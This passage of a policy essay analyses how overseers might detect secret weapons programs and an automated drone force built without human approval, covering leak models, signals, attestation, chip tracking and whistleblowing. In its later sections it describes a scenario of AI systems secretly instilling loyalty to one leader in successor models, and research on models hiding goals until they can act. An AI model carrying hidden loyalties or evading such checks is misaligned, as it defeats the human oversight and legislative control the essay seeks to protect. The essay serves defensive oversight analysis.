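| Soviet biological weapons, from 1973 | 25,000 to 65,000 | About 16 | Purpose, from foreign governments | Anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk | An institute director's defection | Private protests and visits; a Russian ban in 1992 |
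| South African bombs, from 1974 | About 1,000 | 3 from foreign services, 19 from parliament | Purpose and extent, from both | Test shafts in a satellite photograph | The president's admission | A canceled test; the program continued |
| Iraqi nuclear program, 1981–1991 | 7,000 to 27,000 | About 10 | Purpose and extent, from inspectors and foreign services | Workers rushing to empty a bombed building | A defector, then photographs and documents | Dismantling under UN inspection |
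| Ukrainian and Israeli drones, 2025 | A handful in Russia; 112 to 168 in Iran | 1.5 in Russia; 1 to 3 in Iran | Existence, from the target's security services | A driver who found the drones | The attacks | Arrests afterwards |
| Pentagon drone program, from 2023 | Unknown | Not hidden | Details of the weapons, from the public and much of Congress | Legislators' trouble getting briefings | None | New reporting laws |

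### Who found out first, and how

When a government hid a program both at home and abroad, foreign governments usually learned of it before its own legislature did. Soviet intelligence was collecting information on the atomic bomb more than a year before Stimson briefed the first members of Congress. The Soviets found South Africa's test shafts by satellite almost 16 years before de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. Allied inspectors reported German breaches of the Versailles treaty about two years before Scheidemann described some of them in the Reichstag. The stealth fighter was an exception, because the Air Force kept a few legislators on the defense committees informed.

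No auditor is known to have been the first to discover the program in any of the cases. Spending did prompt Wenkel and Engel to ask questions, but officials could discuss it without admitting what it was for. Much more came out through people who had worked in or near the programs, and through accidents such as the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the F-117 crash and the stray rockets that hit Tarmiya. Records became useful once overseers knew what they were investigating. Inspectors in South Africa used 15 years of operating logs to check the uranium declaration, but the logs had not led them to the program.

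In at least five of the cases, overseers knew or suspected a good deal about the program while the work continued. The Reichstag had no majority for stopping secret rearmament, and members of Congress deferred to the War Department in wartime. Western governments suspected the Soviet and South African programs for years but could not end them, and they knew that Iraq was working on centrifuges while Washington favored Iraq against Iran. In 2003, the United States and Britain did go to war over a suspected weapons program, but it did not exist.

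These cases cannot show how often hidden programs are found, because the table includes only programs that were discovered. They also left an unusual amount of evidence. Historians know about Lohmann's fund largely from captured German records. The Soviet and South African programs came to light as the governments behind them were losing or giving up power, and the Iraqi one after a military defeat. A government that stayed in power and kept its program secret would leave much less evidence. South Africa, which dismantled its bombs in secret, came close to keeping its program hidden.

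### How accurate nuclear intelligence has been

Nuclear intelligence offers a larger sample. Analysts regularly recorded which countries they expected to build bombs, so researchers can now check those assessments, including the ones for countries where nothing happened. Alex Bollfrass used government archives to compare American, British, and East and West German assessments from the Cold War. In a 2018 summary for Good Authority, a political science website, he reported that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European estimates were wrong half the time.

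According to Bollfrass, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The exaggeration of Iraq's program in 2002 was therefore a rare kind of error, unlike the more typical underestimate before 1991. He argues that the public has a poor opinion of intelligence partly because legislative inquiries and reporters examine failures but seldom routine successes.

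He also found that analysts did worse on larger and more complex programs. Melman's argument that a big weapons program is hard to hide can still be right, because an analyst can know that a program exists and misjudge its progress. A larger program gives off more signs that it exists, but it also has more parts whose progress analysts must estimate. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that a civilian nuclear energy program makes a parallel weapons program more likely to be detected, while Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies were more likely to mischaracterize programs that produced nuclear energy. These claims can both be true if Miller's is about whether agencies detect a program and Bollfrass's is about how accurately they judge its extent.

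Stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence. Bollfrass argues that inspectors make secret work harder to conceal even when they only check the accounts of declared plants. Iraq's laboratories at Tuwaitha were an exception. Analysts were less accurate about programs that relied heavily on imports, surprisingly, since foreign purchases ought to leave a trail. British and American intelligence watched Khan buying equipment early in his career and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Treaties were more informative. Analysts could learn a lot from the restrictions a government refused to accept, though they did not simply believe its promises.

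By contrast, *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, found that the United States had overestimated other states' nuclear programs much more often than it had underestimated them or been right. The paper covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and attributed the overestimates mainly to policy-related causes.

The choice of countries probably explains some of the disagreement, because a study restricted to states with suspected programs leaves out the many easy cases. The period matters too, as Miller (2021) shows in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*. He examined nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted an assessment as correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the specified time, usually ten years, or if they gave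 it worse than even odds and it did not happen. Another 54 assessments were too vague to test because they used words such as "could" or "might".

Close to 80 percent of the testable assessments were correct. The percentages in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* imply these counts:

| Years | Correct predictions that a country would pursue weapons | Correct predictions that it would not |
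|---|---|---|
| 1957–1958 | 14 of 32 | 7 of 11 |
| 1960–1966 | 43 of 51 | 92 of 105 |
| Total | 57 of 83 | 99 of 116 |

In the late 1950s, analysts raised 18 false alarms and missed 4 cases. From 1960, they raised 8 false alarms and missed 13. A study that gave more weight to the early estimates would therefore find mostly exaggeration, while one that began in the 1960s would find more underestimates. But even from 1960, the ratio of misses to false alarms was 13 to 8, far below Bollfrass's ten to one.

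Miller concluded that analysts had improved by learning from their early mistakes. He also considered better technology, but this seems a weaker explanation. The first American spy satellites, which came into use in 1959, concentrated on nuclear programs in countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates had improved for West Germany, Japan and other allies. A photograph of a reactor also would not have shown whether its owner would later decide to build a bomb.

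An intelligence service can have a high accuracy rate and still miss every hidden program. Suppose that 10 of 150 countries are secretly building nuclear weapons, and the service reports that none are. It is right about 140 countries, or 93 percent, but has found none of the programs. Because most countries are not building nuclear weapons, and analysts get credit each time they correctly say so, a very good overall record can coexist with a failure as large as the one over Iraq.

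Real analysts did much better than the service in that example. Always predicting that nothing would happen would have been right in 63 percent of Miller's assessments. In the 74 assessments where a country did pursue weapons in the way being assessed, analysts had predicted it 57 times, or 77 percent. They gave an event no chance 36 times, and it happened in three of those cases.

Miller's figures are limited evidence about secret programs. West Germany and Japan, both open societies allied with the United States, account for a fifth of the assessments. All the assessments also predate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave its members a new reason to hide weapons work. To check whether this mattered, Miller scored one later estimate, from 1974, and found 89 percent of its assessments correct. But he was measuring predictions about intentions. An analyst in 1985 could have judged correctly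 that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb without knowing that Iraq was building magnets for enriching uranium.

Neither Bollfrass nor Miller measured how often legislatures or auditors discover what their own governments are hiding. A formula for leaks offers one way to estimate the risk that an insider will reveal a program, whoever the program is hidden from.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to show that the huge plots in popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago. He modeled the chance that somebody inside a secret would give it away, deliberately or by mistake:

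L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the chance of exposure within t years, N is the number of people keeping the secret, and p is the chance that each person exposes it in a given year. The model assumes that leaks are independent and that one leak is enough to end the secret.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had been exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each one came out, and calculated p from that.

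| Secret | People | Years | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's internet surveillance program PRISM, exposed by Edward Snowden in 2013 | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest figure, about four in a million per person per year, to give the conspirators the best possible odds.

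A simpler version of the formula is easier to work with:

L = 1 − e^(−pNt)

Here pNt is the expected number of leaks. For the Manhattan Project at its peak size, that is 0.000004 × 130,000 × 3, or 1.56, which makes the chance of at least one leak 79 percent. The same calculation gives very different results for smaller programs:

| Example | People | Years | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
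| Manhattan Project | 130,000 | 3 | 79% |
| Iraq's nuclear program, highest staff estimate | 27,000 | 10 | 66% |
| South Africa's nuclear program | 1,000 | 15 | 6% |
| A hypothetical software team | 50 | 3 | 0.06% |

Grimes's published formula gives 70 percent for the Manhattan Project and 64 percent for Iraq. These figures differ from the corrected ones because he calculated the chance of at least one leak in a year and then used it as the expected number of leaks. A chance cannot be higher than 1, so his formula never puts the first-year risk above 63 percent, even if millions of people know the secret. For small groups, the published and corrected formulas give almost the same answer.

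### How far to trust the formula

Readers found another error within days of publication. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, Jonathan Jones, posting as nmrqip (2016), pointed out that the equations failed when the number of people changed over time. As conspirators died or left, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out fell, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) replaced the faulty equations that March in *Correction*. The error did not affect calculations with a constant number of people, including the ones above.

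The value of p is a more serious weakness. The FBI case gives a leak rate about 60 times the one Grimes used. At that rate, South Africa's chance of exposure over 15 years rises from 6 percent to 97 percent, and the software team's from 0.06 percent to almost 4 percent. Martin Robbins, another reader, objected that three cases with such different results could not yield a general value. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had cautiously chosen the lowest. Grimes (2021) reused the old rate and added no new cases when he applied the model to the pandemic in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

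The number of people is uncertain too. The 30,000 in the PRISM case is the agency's entire staff, and Grimes accepted that far fewer probably knew about the program. If the true number was 3,000, the leak rate was about ten times as high. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) argues that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many employees could expose a secret, because compartmentalization keeps most of them ignorant. If only 1,000 people knew enough to expose the Manhattan Project, the formula gives a chance of exposure of about 1 percent instead of 79 percent.

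Hagen's other main objection is that Grimes studied only secrets that had been exposed. Nobody can count the ones that lasted, so the sample probably makes leaks look more common than they are. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his generous staff figures more than offset it. This can't be checked, because the two errors push the estimate in opposite directions and nobody knows the size of either. Some successful secrets surface much later. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014), American codebreakers discovered Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project by decrypting intelligence messages, an effort that lasted from 1943 to 1980. A count based on such decrypted messages would miss spies whose messages remained unread.

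The Tuskegee case fits the model especially badly. Grimes counted 25 years, starting when penicillin became a known cure, but officials had been deceiving the men since 1932. Using 40 years would lower the estimated leak rate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million, a fairly small change. The bigger problem is that the doctors published their findings in medical journals all along, so other doctors could read about what they were hiding from their patients.

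Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders. His formula gives South Africa a 6 percent chance of exposure over 15 years, yet a satellite found its test site about three years after Vorster approved the work. The formula therefore poorly predicts whether a particular program will come to light. It does support the more limited conclusion, which Hagen accepts if other things are equal, that a secret shared by fewer people is less likely to leak.

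### Leaks that changed nothing

The Manhattan Project is a good test of Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. At four in a million, the formula predicts one or two leaks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, security officers handled more than 1,500, as well as about 100 suspected cases of espionage. No member of Congress is known to have learned from any of the recorded leaks that Congress was paying for a bomb.

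Most of those leaks were careless remarks, whereas Grimes meant disclosures serious enough to end the secret. But the seriousness of a disclosure depends partly on who hears it and what they do next. A leak happens when information gets out. Detection happens when an overseer receives the information and understands what it means, and a response is an attempt to stop, change or control the program. The chance of a response is therefore a product:

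chance of response = chance of a leak × chance of detection after a leak × chance of action after detection

If the chance of a leak were 79 percent and each of the two later steps had an even chance, the chance of discovery would be only about 20 percent. The even chances are illustrative, but programs did escape detection at each stage. The driver who found drones in Russia told his employer, but the security service never heard about it. American agencies had satellite pictures of the Sverdlovsk accident for months before they knew to look at them. Schneller correctly described German submarine work in Spain to the Reichstag, and the mainstream press ignored him.

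The PRISM case has a similar history. Hagen notes that Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two agency employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information. The press covered some of this and Congress got involved, but little changed until Snowden produced documents in 2013. Grimes measured the time until Snowden's disclosure rather than the earlier ones.

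Even solid evidence may not lead to action. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) reports on a two-year project in which more than 50 officials, intelligence officers and academics reviewed eight cases of nuclear or missile proliferation. They concluded that US failures to act effectively were "rarely due to a lack of timely intelligence". At least half the time, policymakers who had good, repeated warnings played them down because they cared more about something else or saw no attractive way to intervene.

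Israel was the clearest example. According to Sokolski, American agencies had considerable evidence that Israelis had stolen weapons-grade uranium from a plant in Pennsylvania, that Israel had tested a nuclear device, and that it had repeatedly deceived American inspectors. Washington also did little about Pakistan. Sokolski says the agencies understood Pakistan's progress well, while Bollfrass says they underestimated it. The agencies may have had enough evidence to justify action and still misjudged how fast Pakistan was moving.

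The agencies were reluctant to press for action because they wanted to stay out of policy decisions and feared losing their sources if officials used the intelligence publicly. In Pakistan's case, protecting sources close to Khan's network made it harder to discuss the problem openly.

Washington responded much faster to South Korea. Congress had discovered that India used American heavy water, which some reactors need to run, in making its 1974 bomb, although the State Department had denied it. Congress then passed a stricter nonproliferation law in 1978 over the department's objections. Sokolski writes that when evidence of a South Korean weapons effort emerged soon afterwards, the White House acted almost immediately because it did not want to be caught out again. It also moved early against Taiwan's program, when the United States was establishing relations with Beijing and was particularly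 sensitive to any sign of a Taiwanese bomb.

Sokolski runs an organization that campaigns for stronger action against nuclear proliferation, and the project judged the old warnings with hindsight that officials at the time lacked. He still offers persuasive evidence that better intelligence alone would not have stopped Israel or Pakistan. But a government that acted more readily on early warnings would also act more often on false ones, such as the reports about Iraq's aluminum tubes.

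## What would reveal an automated force built without human approval

Most governments in the earlier cases had to hide factories, laboratories or large sums of money. A government that wanted a replacement force might have much less to hide, because it could convert a force it had already declared by changing the software in drones that its legislature knew about and had funded. It could also build a second force in secret, with its own machines, depots and staff. The two approaches would leave very different signs, so an overseer watching for a second force could easily miss a conversion.

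### What a second force would give off

A second, unapproved force would have to go through the same stages as an ordinary weapons program, from development to maintenance. Each stage would produce signs that some overseer could notice, though most of them would also have innocent explanations.

| Stage | Possible signal | Who could see it | How ambiguous it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Engineers adapting a model to choose targets | Colleagues, suppliers | Very: lawful drones need the same work |
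| Computing | Chip purchases, a data center's cooling and power use | Foreign service, auditor | Very: companies run similar sites |
| Vehicles and munitions | Orders for more airframes and warheads than declared units hold | Auditor, foreign service | Very for motors and batteries, much less for warheads |
| Integration and field tests | Drones flying in groups, crashes, a new test range | Foreign service, local people | Fairly: the lawful force also holds tests |
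| Storage and upkeep | Guarded depots, charging equipment, spare parts | Foreign service, visiting legislators | Fairly: a depot can look like a warehouse |
| Command links | Radio traffic, a control center outside the usual chain of command | Foreign service, military signals staff | Fairly: encryption hides the orders but not the traffic |
| Money | Payments that match no declared program | Auditor, defense committees | Very, if the accounts are poor |
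| People | Builders, guards and technicians who talk | Any overseer they trust | Little, if they know the purpose |

Money is a weaker signal than it was for most earlier programs. Ukraine's drones reportedly cost about $2,000 each, so 10,000 of them would cost about $20 million, or roughly 0.002 percent of the defense spending the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended for 2027.

Upkeep is harder to disguise, at least once the force is in use. On the assumptions in the earlier example, keeping 1,000 small drones over a country's cities at all times would take 48,000 flights a day. If a technician needed five minutes to change a battery and check the drone, that work alone would take 500 eight-hour shifts a day. Robots might do some of it, but people would have to maintain them. A force in storage needs far fewer people, so this signal would be weakest before the government used the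 drones, when a warning would be most useful.

An auditor's best tool is probably to compare the number of weapons bought with the number that declared units hold. If a ministry paid for 10,000 drones and its declared units hold 8,000, someone has to explain where the other 2,000 went. This check depends on good inventories, though, and armed forces lose and use up cheap drones all the time, which could also explain a gap.

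A government with a large lawful drone program could attribute nearly every signal in the table to that program, much as Soviet institutes could point to their real medical research. A force as small as the one hidden in Russia might not produce most of the signals.

### Why a conversion leaves so little to see

A conversion skips most of these stages because the government already has the drones, depots, trained staff and command links, and pays for them from a published budget.

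*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, may need human authorization on one mission and not on another.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. The missiles carried different warheads, so arms inspectors could tell them apart with equipment that detected neutrons from the warheads, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI systems have no comparable physical property for inspectors to measure. Researchers are trying to work out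 what a model will do by examining its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

Nearly all the useful evidence of a conversion is therefore inside the armed forces and their suppliers. Somebody has to write the new software, test it, approve its release and install it, and each step normally leaves a record. The people who used to give the drones approval might also notice that requests had stopped. But if the government made the change shortly before using the force, they would have little time to notice or to tell anyone.

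A foreign intelligence service might find evidence of such a force in radio traffic recorded during an exercise. A drone that waits for approval has to send a request and receive an answer, so analysts could look for attacks without that exchange. Such attacks would not prove that the force was built to operate without approval, because lawful drones may also finish an attack after losing contact, as some of Ukraine's did in June 2025.

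*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, recommends that outside analysts watch infrastructure and behavior rather than guess what a system "wants". This is good advice for detecting a second force, which needs infrastructure. When an existing force is converted, only its behavior changes, and outsiders may not be able to observe that until the drones attack.

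A government could also combine the two approaches by openly buying more drones than its lawful missions require and later changing their software. Legislators could see the size of the order, and asking what it was for would be their best chance to intervene before the software changed.

### Smaller data centers and downloaded models

AI is weakening some of these signals, beginning with computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could find hidden data centers if states agreed to limit AI development. It measures the size of data centers in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

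A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look odd on a building of its size. Satellites can find most such sites. A 1,000-chip site has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that overseers could not completely rule out that a government had hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

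Developers can now train very capable models at sites near the lower end of that range. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of that rate, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, would complete 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

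Laws and treaty proposals that set the threshold at 10^26 operations may therefore miss some capable models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point in December and said the company had recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the same assumption, a run of 10^25 operations would take 1,000 chips about 290 days, and 1,000 chips are already hard to find.

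Better training methods also keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. An older estimate put the improvement at about threefold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold. If training a model takes 100,000 chips today, training an equally capable one in two years would take about 11,000 at the older rate, which satellites could probably still find, but fewer than 3,000 at the newer rate.

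A government might not need to train a large model. Anyone can download capable models and adapt them, and armed forces already do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, an American system for planning and reports, and ChatBIT, a Chinese military system, both built on models that Meta had released for download. With a downloaded model, someone else has already done the pretraining, which is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The software that recognizes targets on board a drone is even smaller, since it has to run on a chip the drone can carry.

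Computing is therefore a useful signal mainly when a government wants AI near the frontier, perhaps to design new weapons or command a very large force. It is little help in determining whether existing drones need anyone's approval.

### Fewer witnesses and better watchers

AI could also reduce the number of people who know about a program. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimates are based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. If AI systems did a similar share of the work on a secret weapon, fewer people could expose it, and the leak model discussed earlier would give a lower chance of exposure.

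Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups describes a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader, which could develop weapons without any human employees who might report it. It also describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company tells the company's AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on until one of the models runs military robots. The defense ministry might then test the robots, find nothing wrong, and field a replacement force without knowing it.

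That scenario requires AI much more capable than what existed when Forethought published it in April 2025, but researchers had already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Help Net Security compares the problem to malicious software that detects a test environment and stays inactive until it reaches a real target.

A program that replaces people with AI systems still leaves some evidence. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and automatically create records. An overseer with access to those records could learn more from them than from many human witnesses. But someone would have to disclose the records before a reporter could see them, and the people running the program may control who can read them.

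AI also helps overseers search collections of material too large to read in full. A program that checked every satellite picture for roadblocks might have found the Sverdlovsk accident months sooner. In one test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, an automated classifier searching satellite images found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Automation therefore helped most with sites that were already fairly conspicuous.

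Outside researchers can now estimate the capacity of foreign sites as well as locate them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But these tools most help organizations that already have the data. Foreign intelligence services have satellites and intercepted communications, while a legislature relies mainly on information from its own government.

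Better analysis can also make governments less willing to share data. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that the records of chip use that a country shares to show it is complying with a treaty might also reveal how quickly it could mobilize its computing power. The country might then provide less data, which would leave the other side less certain and lead it to ask for more.

### Chips, whistleblowers and loyal machines

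The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has proposed an agreement under which states would register and monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI concludes that a cheat who trained a model across many small, unregistered sites would be highly unlikely to keep the operation secret. The cheat would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician could report the operation in return for a reward and protection, and states could demand "challenge inspections" of suspicious places.

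Scher and Thiergart (2024), both on MIRI's staff, had earlier been more doubtful about finding hidden sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they thought a state could probably hide groups of 5,000 chips, with each group using about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such sites might do the work of one data center with 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore preferred to track the chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants are needed to make them.

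MIRI's confidence also depends on tracking chips, so the two papers are closer than they first appear. MIRI assumes that states have already found and registered nearly all AI chips, which nobody has done. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and they think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

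The precedent for challenge inspections is also discouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since it took effect in 1997, but no state has used them, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025).

MIRI and Forethought disagree more sharply about witnesses. MIRI expects a secret operation to need many people, some of whom would talk, while Forethought fears that it might need hardly any. MIRI's argument is stronger for a large second force, which would need a lot of equipment at many sites, and Forethought's is stronger for a conversion, which would be done through software. People still write, approve and install most military software, or at least supervise the work, but their number could fall quickly.

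Scher and Thiergart also rate whistleblower programs as likely to be effective. They expect domestic rules to be easier to enforce than a treaty, partly because AI companies are more likely than a hostile state to have whistleblowers. They assume that the government enforces the rules. If the government itself is building the force, an employee would report it to the legislature or the press, and the government could prosecute the employee for revealing secrets.

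### How signals add up

Two simple calculations show how much it matters whether the automated force comes from building a second force or converting an existing one. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

Suppose a second force gives off five signals, and overseers have a 20 percent chance of detecting each one in any year. If the signals are independent, meaning that missing one does not make overseers more likely to miss another, the chance of detecting at least one is:

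chance of detection = 1 − 0.8^(number of signals × years)

That gives 67 percent after one year and 96 percent after three. A conversion might take only six months and produce two signals, perhaps an unusual test and a worried engineer, in which case the same formula gives 20 percent.

The high figures for the second force depend heavily on the signals being independent, and often they aren't. A single cover story can explain a purchase, a building and a test, and a single classification rule can shut out both an auditor and a legislator. Suppose there is an even chance that the government has a cover story good enough to hide all five signals, and that without one, overseers have a 40 percent chance of detecting each signal in a year. The average chance of detecting each signal is still 20 percent.

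| Example | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent signals | 67% | 96% |
| Five signals that one cover may defeat | 46% | 50% |

Waiting longer hardly helps in the case shown in the second row, because a cover that worked in the first year keeps working. An overseer would do better to add a source that the cover does not affect, such as a worker inside the depot, than to add a third satellite.

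Detection also has to be reliable enough to act on. Suppose that 1 percent of governments are secretly building such a force, that overseers detect 67 percent of those in a year, and that they raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the others. In 10,000 cases, there would be 67 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 12 percent of alarms would be correct. An alarm would then justify an investigation but not an accusation, much less a war like the one that followed the false alarm over Iraq in 2003.

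Overseers could require two independent signals before raising an alarm. If each of the five signals had a 1 percent chance of appearing falsely in a year, which gives roughly the 5 percent used above, about 73 percent of alarms would be correct. But overseers would detect only 26 percent of real programs in the first year. Correlated signals would also invalidate this calculation, because two reports that seem independent may come from the same mistaken source.

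No formula can determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one real program. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, and each government chose its number by making a political judgment, not a seismological one, about how much uncertainty it would accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

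### What each remedy would catch

Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to make a replacement force easier to detect. Few would work equally well against both a second force and a conversion.

| Remedy | Second force | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Software inspection and attestation | Misses drones that nobody declared | Could catch it, if the checks are continuous |
| Advance notice of tests | Could catch outdoor tests | Misses changes tested only on a computer |
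| Chip tracking | Catches only a force that needs a large data center | Misses it |
| Protected whistleblowing | Could catch it, if staff know the purpose | Could catch it, but few people may know |
| Legislators' access to classified programs | Could catch it, if the access covers every program | Could catch it, if officials must report software changes |

Attestation is the remedy best suited to a conversion. A protected chip in the drone calculates a digital fingerprint of the software the drone is running, signs it with a secret key, and sends it to an overseer, who compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. The overseer does not need to read the code each time. This partly answers Altmann's objection that an owner could load different software as soon as the inspectors left.

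Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, developed such a method mainly for data centers and suggested that engineers might adapt it to drones. They acknowledged that a government could stop the verification at any moment and break its commitments. Rival states can respond to this in kind, which may lead both to keep their commitments, but a parliament has no drones of its own. If the government's drones stopped reporting, parliament would know that something had changed, but possibly only hours before an attack.

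Aarne and Petrie add that whoever controls a largely AI-based military will effectively control the country, so guarantees about its chain of command could be valuable domestically as well. But if the defense ministry alone can add versions to the list of approved software, it can add the version on a converted drone, and the drone will pass attestation. A court or a legislative office would therefore have to approve new versions too. Even then, the fingerprint proves only that the drone is running approved software, which could still contain a hidden loyalty.

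Treaty proposals for military AI have similar gaps. Help Net Security describes one in which states would first agree which model weights, code, training data and logs to show each other, with protections for secrets. Each state's use of computing for military AI would then be tracked. The inspection could in principle reveal a missing authorization check, but only in the code that a state chose to show. Tracking computing would not reveal it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker's view that preparation could reduce the problems of AI verification to the level of those in nuclear arms control. This is more plausible for large training runs than for the software in a drone.

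If tests had to be announced in advance, an unannounced one would be a clearer sign of a hidden program. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. A similar domestic rule could require the defense ministry to tell the legislature the date, place and software version before any test in which a weapon may attack without human approval. An unannounced test would then break the rule, whatever its purpose, so an overseer who learned of one would not have to prove what it was for. The first evidence might come from villagers who saw a swarm of drones. The rule would be much less useful for detecting a change that engineers tested only in simulation.

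Chip tracking is technically the most promising method, because so few factories make advanced chips. It would help inspectors find a secret project to train frontier AI. But the chips in small drones fall far below MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s, and lowering the threshold to include them would mean tracking a vast number of ordinary electronic devices.

Protected whistleblowing is the only remedy in the table that does not depend on accurate reports from a machine or a ministry. Forethought proposes changing American law so that people in national security jobs can take concerns to Congress. Such a law would work better if it also specified what to report. A software engineer who knew that removing an authorization check was illegal, and which committee to call, would have something clear to report, unlike the driver who found Ukraine's drones. Guards and warehouse staff at a second force's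 depot might see far more equipment than the engineer but understand less about it.

Giving legislators access to classified programs would help with both kinds of force, because legislators control the money and can question officials under oath. In the United States, Congress could close the gap in the 30-day rule for special access programs by also requiring notice whenever officials remove or weaken an authorization check, whatever the weapon's classification. Officials determined to break the law might not send the notice, but everyone who knew it was due would then have to stay silent.

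Forethought also recommends that the government log all its use of AI, that software automatically flag suspicious behavior to a court or committee, and that GAO gain more capacity to audit AI in national security agencies. Logs would be especially useful if they showed who approved each use of force. But Daley, writing about secret training runs, warns that a regime that detects a breach only after the decisive step provides information rather than a warning. A log that reaches a committee after an unapproved attack would also come too late to warn anyone, so logs would have to cover software updates and tests as well as attacks.

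These remedies would also create security risks. Attestation adds a component that an enemy might attack, and notice of tests creates documents that a spy might steal. Both risks seem tolerable if only a few cleared people receive the information, but the armed forces would have reason to object to publishing it.

### The commitment made in Shenzhen

States have so far made only a general promise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

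There is no known way to verify the commitment, and Bessent's description does not make clear what it requires. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each attack, or only that an officer decided earlier to launch the drones. A force without authorization checks might satisfy the looser meaning. The commitment could still be useful if it leads the two governments to define "involved" and test ways to verify compliance.

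An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. Daley proposes that experts test methods for monitoring AI in the same way, before governments settle on negotiating positions. The cycles would need to be much shorter because the technology is changing so fast.
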